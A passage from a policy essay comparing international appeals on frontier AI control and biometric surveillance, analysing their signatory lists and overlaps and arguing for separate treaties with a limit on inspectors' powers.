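Other governments might leave too. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want compulsory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". They say AI development and use must comply with international law, but they do not mention surveillance.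 The signatories include the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates and the presidents of Kazakhstan and Kenya. The ban letter names Kenya and the Emirates as places where surveillance has harmed rights. Neither the United States nor China had signed when Finland published the text.

Nobody knows which of these leaders would have refused to sign a text that criticised surveillance. Many of their governments had accepted UNESCO's sentence against it in 2021, when doing so had no consequences for them. But a clause strong enough to make police turn off cameras is also the kind most likely to lose signatures.

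Campaigners could avoid much of this problem by seeking separate agreements on surveillance and frontier AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as proof that smaller states and civil society can produce binding rules when the largest military powers refuse to join. That model suits surveillance better than frontier AI. If 40 countries ban remote biometric recognition, their people benefit even if China doesn't join. But a halt to frontier AI in those countries would leave everyone in almost as much danger if the United States and China carried on. An alliance can campaign for both agreements without asking the same governments to sign them.

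The frontier treaty should still include one limit on surveillance, which is to restrict inspectors to hardware and training records. Some of the governments enforcing the treaty would have a record of watching their critics, and verification would give them new powers. The restriction would protect people in those countries, and it would be a much smaller concession for a government than giving up its cameras.

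### Three lists of signatories

If surveillance already united the two camps, many of the same organisations should appear on the main appeals about it and about advanced AI.

| Appeal | Date of the list | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ban letter on biometric surveillance, June 2021 | 21 December 2021 | 193 organisational entries, plus individuals |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 100 organisations, plus individuals |
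| Call for a moratorium on frontier AI | 29 September 2026 | More than 60 organisations and experts combined |

Only one organisation, the Brazilian research group Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet, appears on both the Global Call's list and the ban letter's list, which Access Now maintains. The September statement and the Global Call share at least one supporter, Media Rights Agenda. The overlap between the September statement and the ban letter has not been counted, but it may well be larger, since both drew on digital rights groups.

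These small numbers are weak evidence of disagreement, because an organisation can be missing from a list for many reasons. Amnesty International and European Digital Rights helped draft the ban letter but are not on its list of organisations. Media Rights Agenda says it endorsed the Global Call as an organisation, but the campaign's website does not list it. Lists also grow after publication. The ban letter had 179 signatories from 55 countries at its release, according to LRWC, a Canadian lawyers' group that signed it.

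PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety support the Global Call but could not have signed the ban letter in June 2021 because they did not yet exist. The campaign group SumOfUs signed the ban letter, later renamed itself Ekō, and now supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside several catastrophic-risk groups, a connection that anyone comparing only the names would miss.

The lists do show that organisations had not yet built a shared campaign around these appeals. The four letters Pielemeier compared also had relatively few signatories in common. He attributes this partly to poor coordination, since different organisers prepared the letters separately at about the same time. Poor coordination would be easier to fix than disagreement between groups that had considered and rejected each other's demands.

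The lists also provide a little evidence about China. No organisation from mainland China appears on the ban letter, but at least four support the Global Call: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and the AI company Z.ai. They support it even though it mentions mass surveillance as one possible red line. A letter that demanded a ban and accused China by name would have been far riskier for them to sign. But the Global Call does not commit its supporters to any particular red line, and none of the four can speak for the Chinese government, so their support is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a treaty restricting its own cameras.
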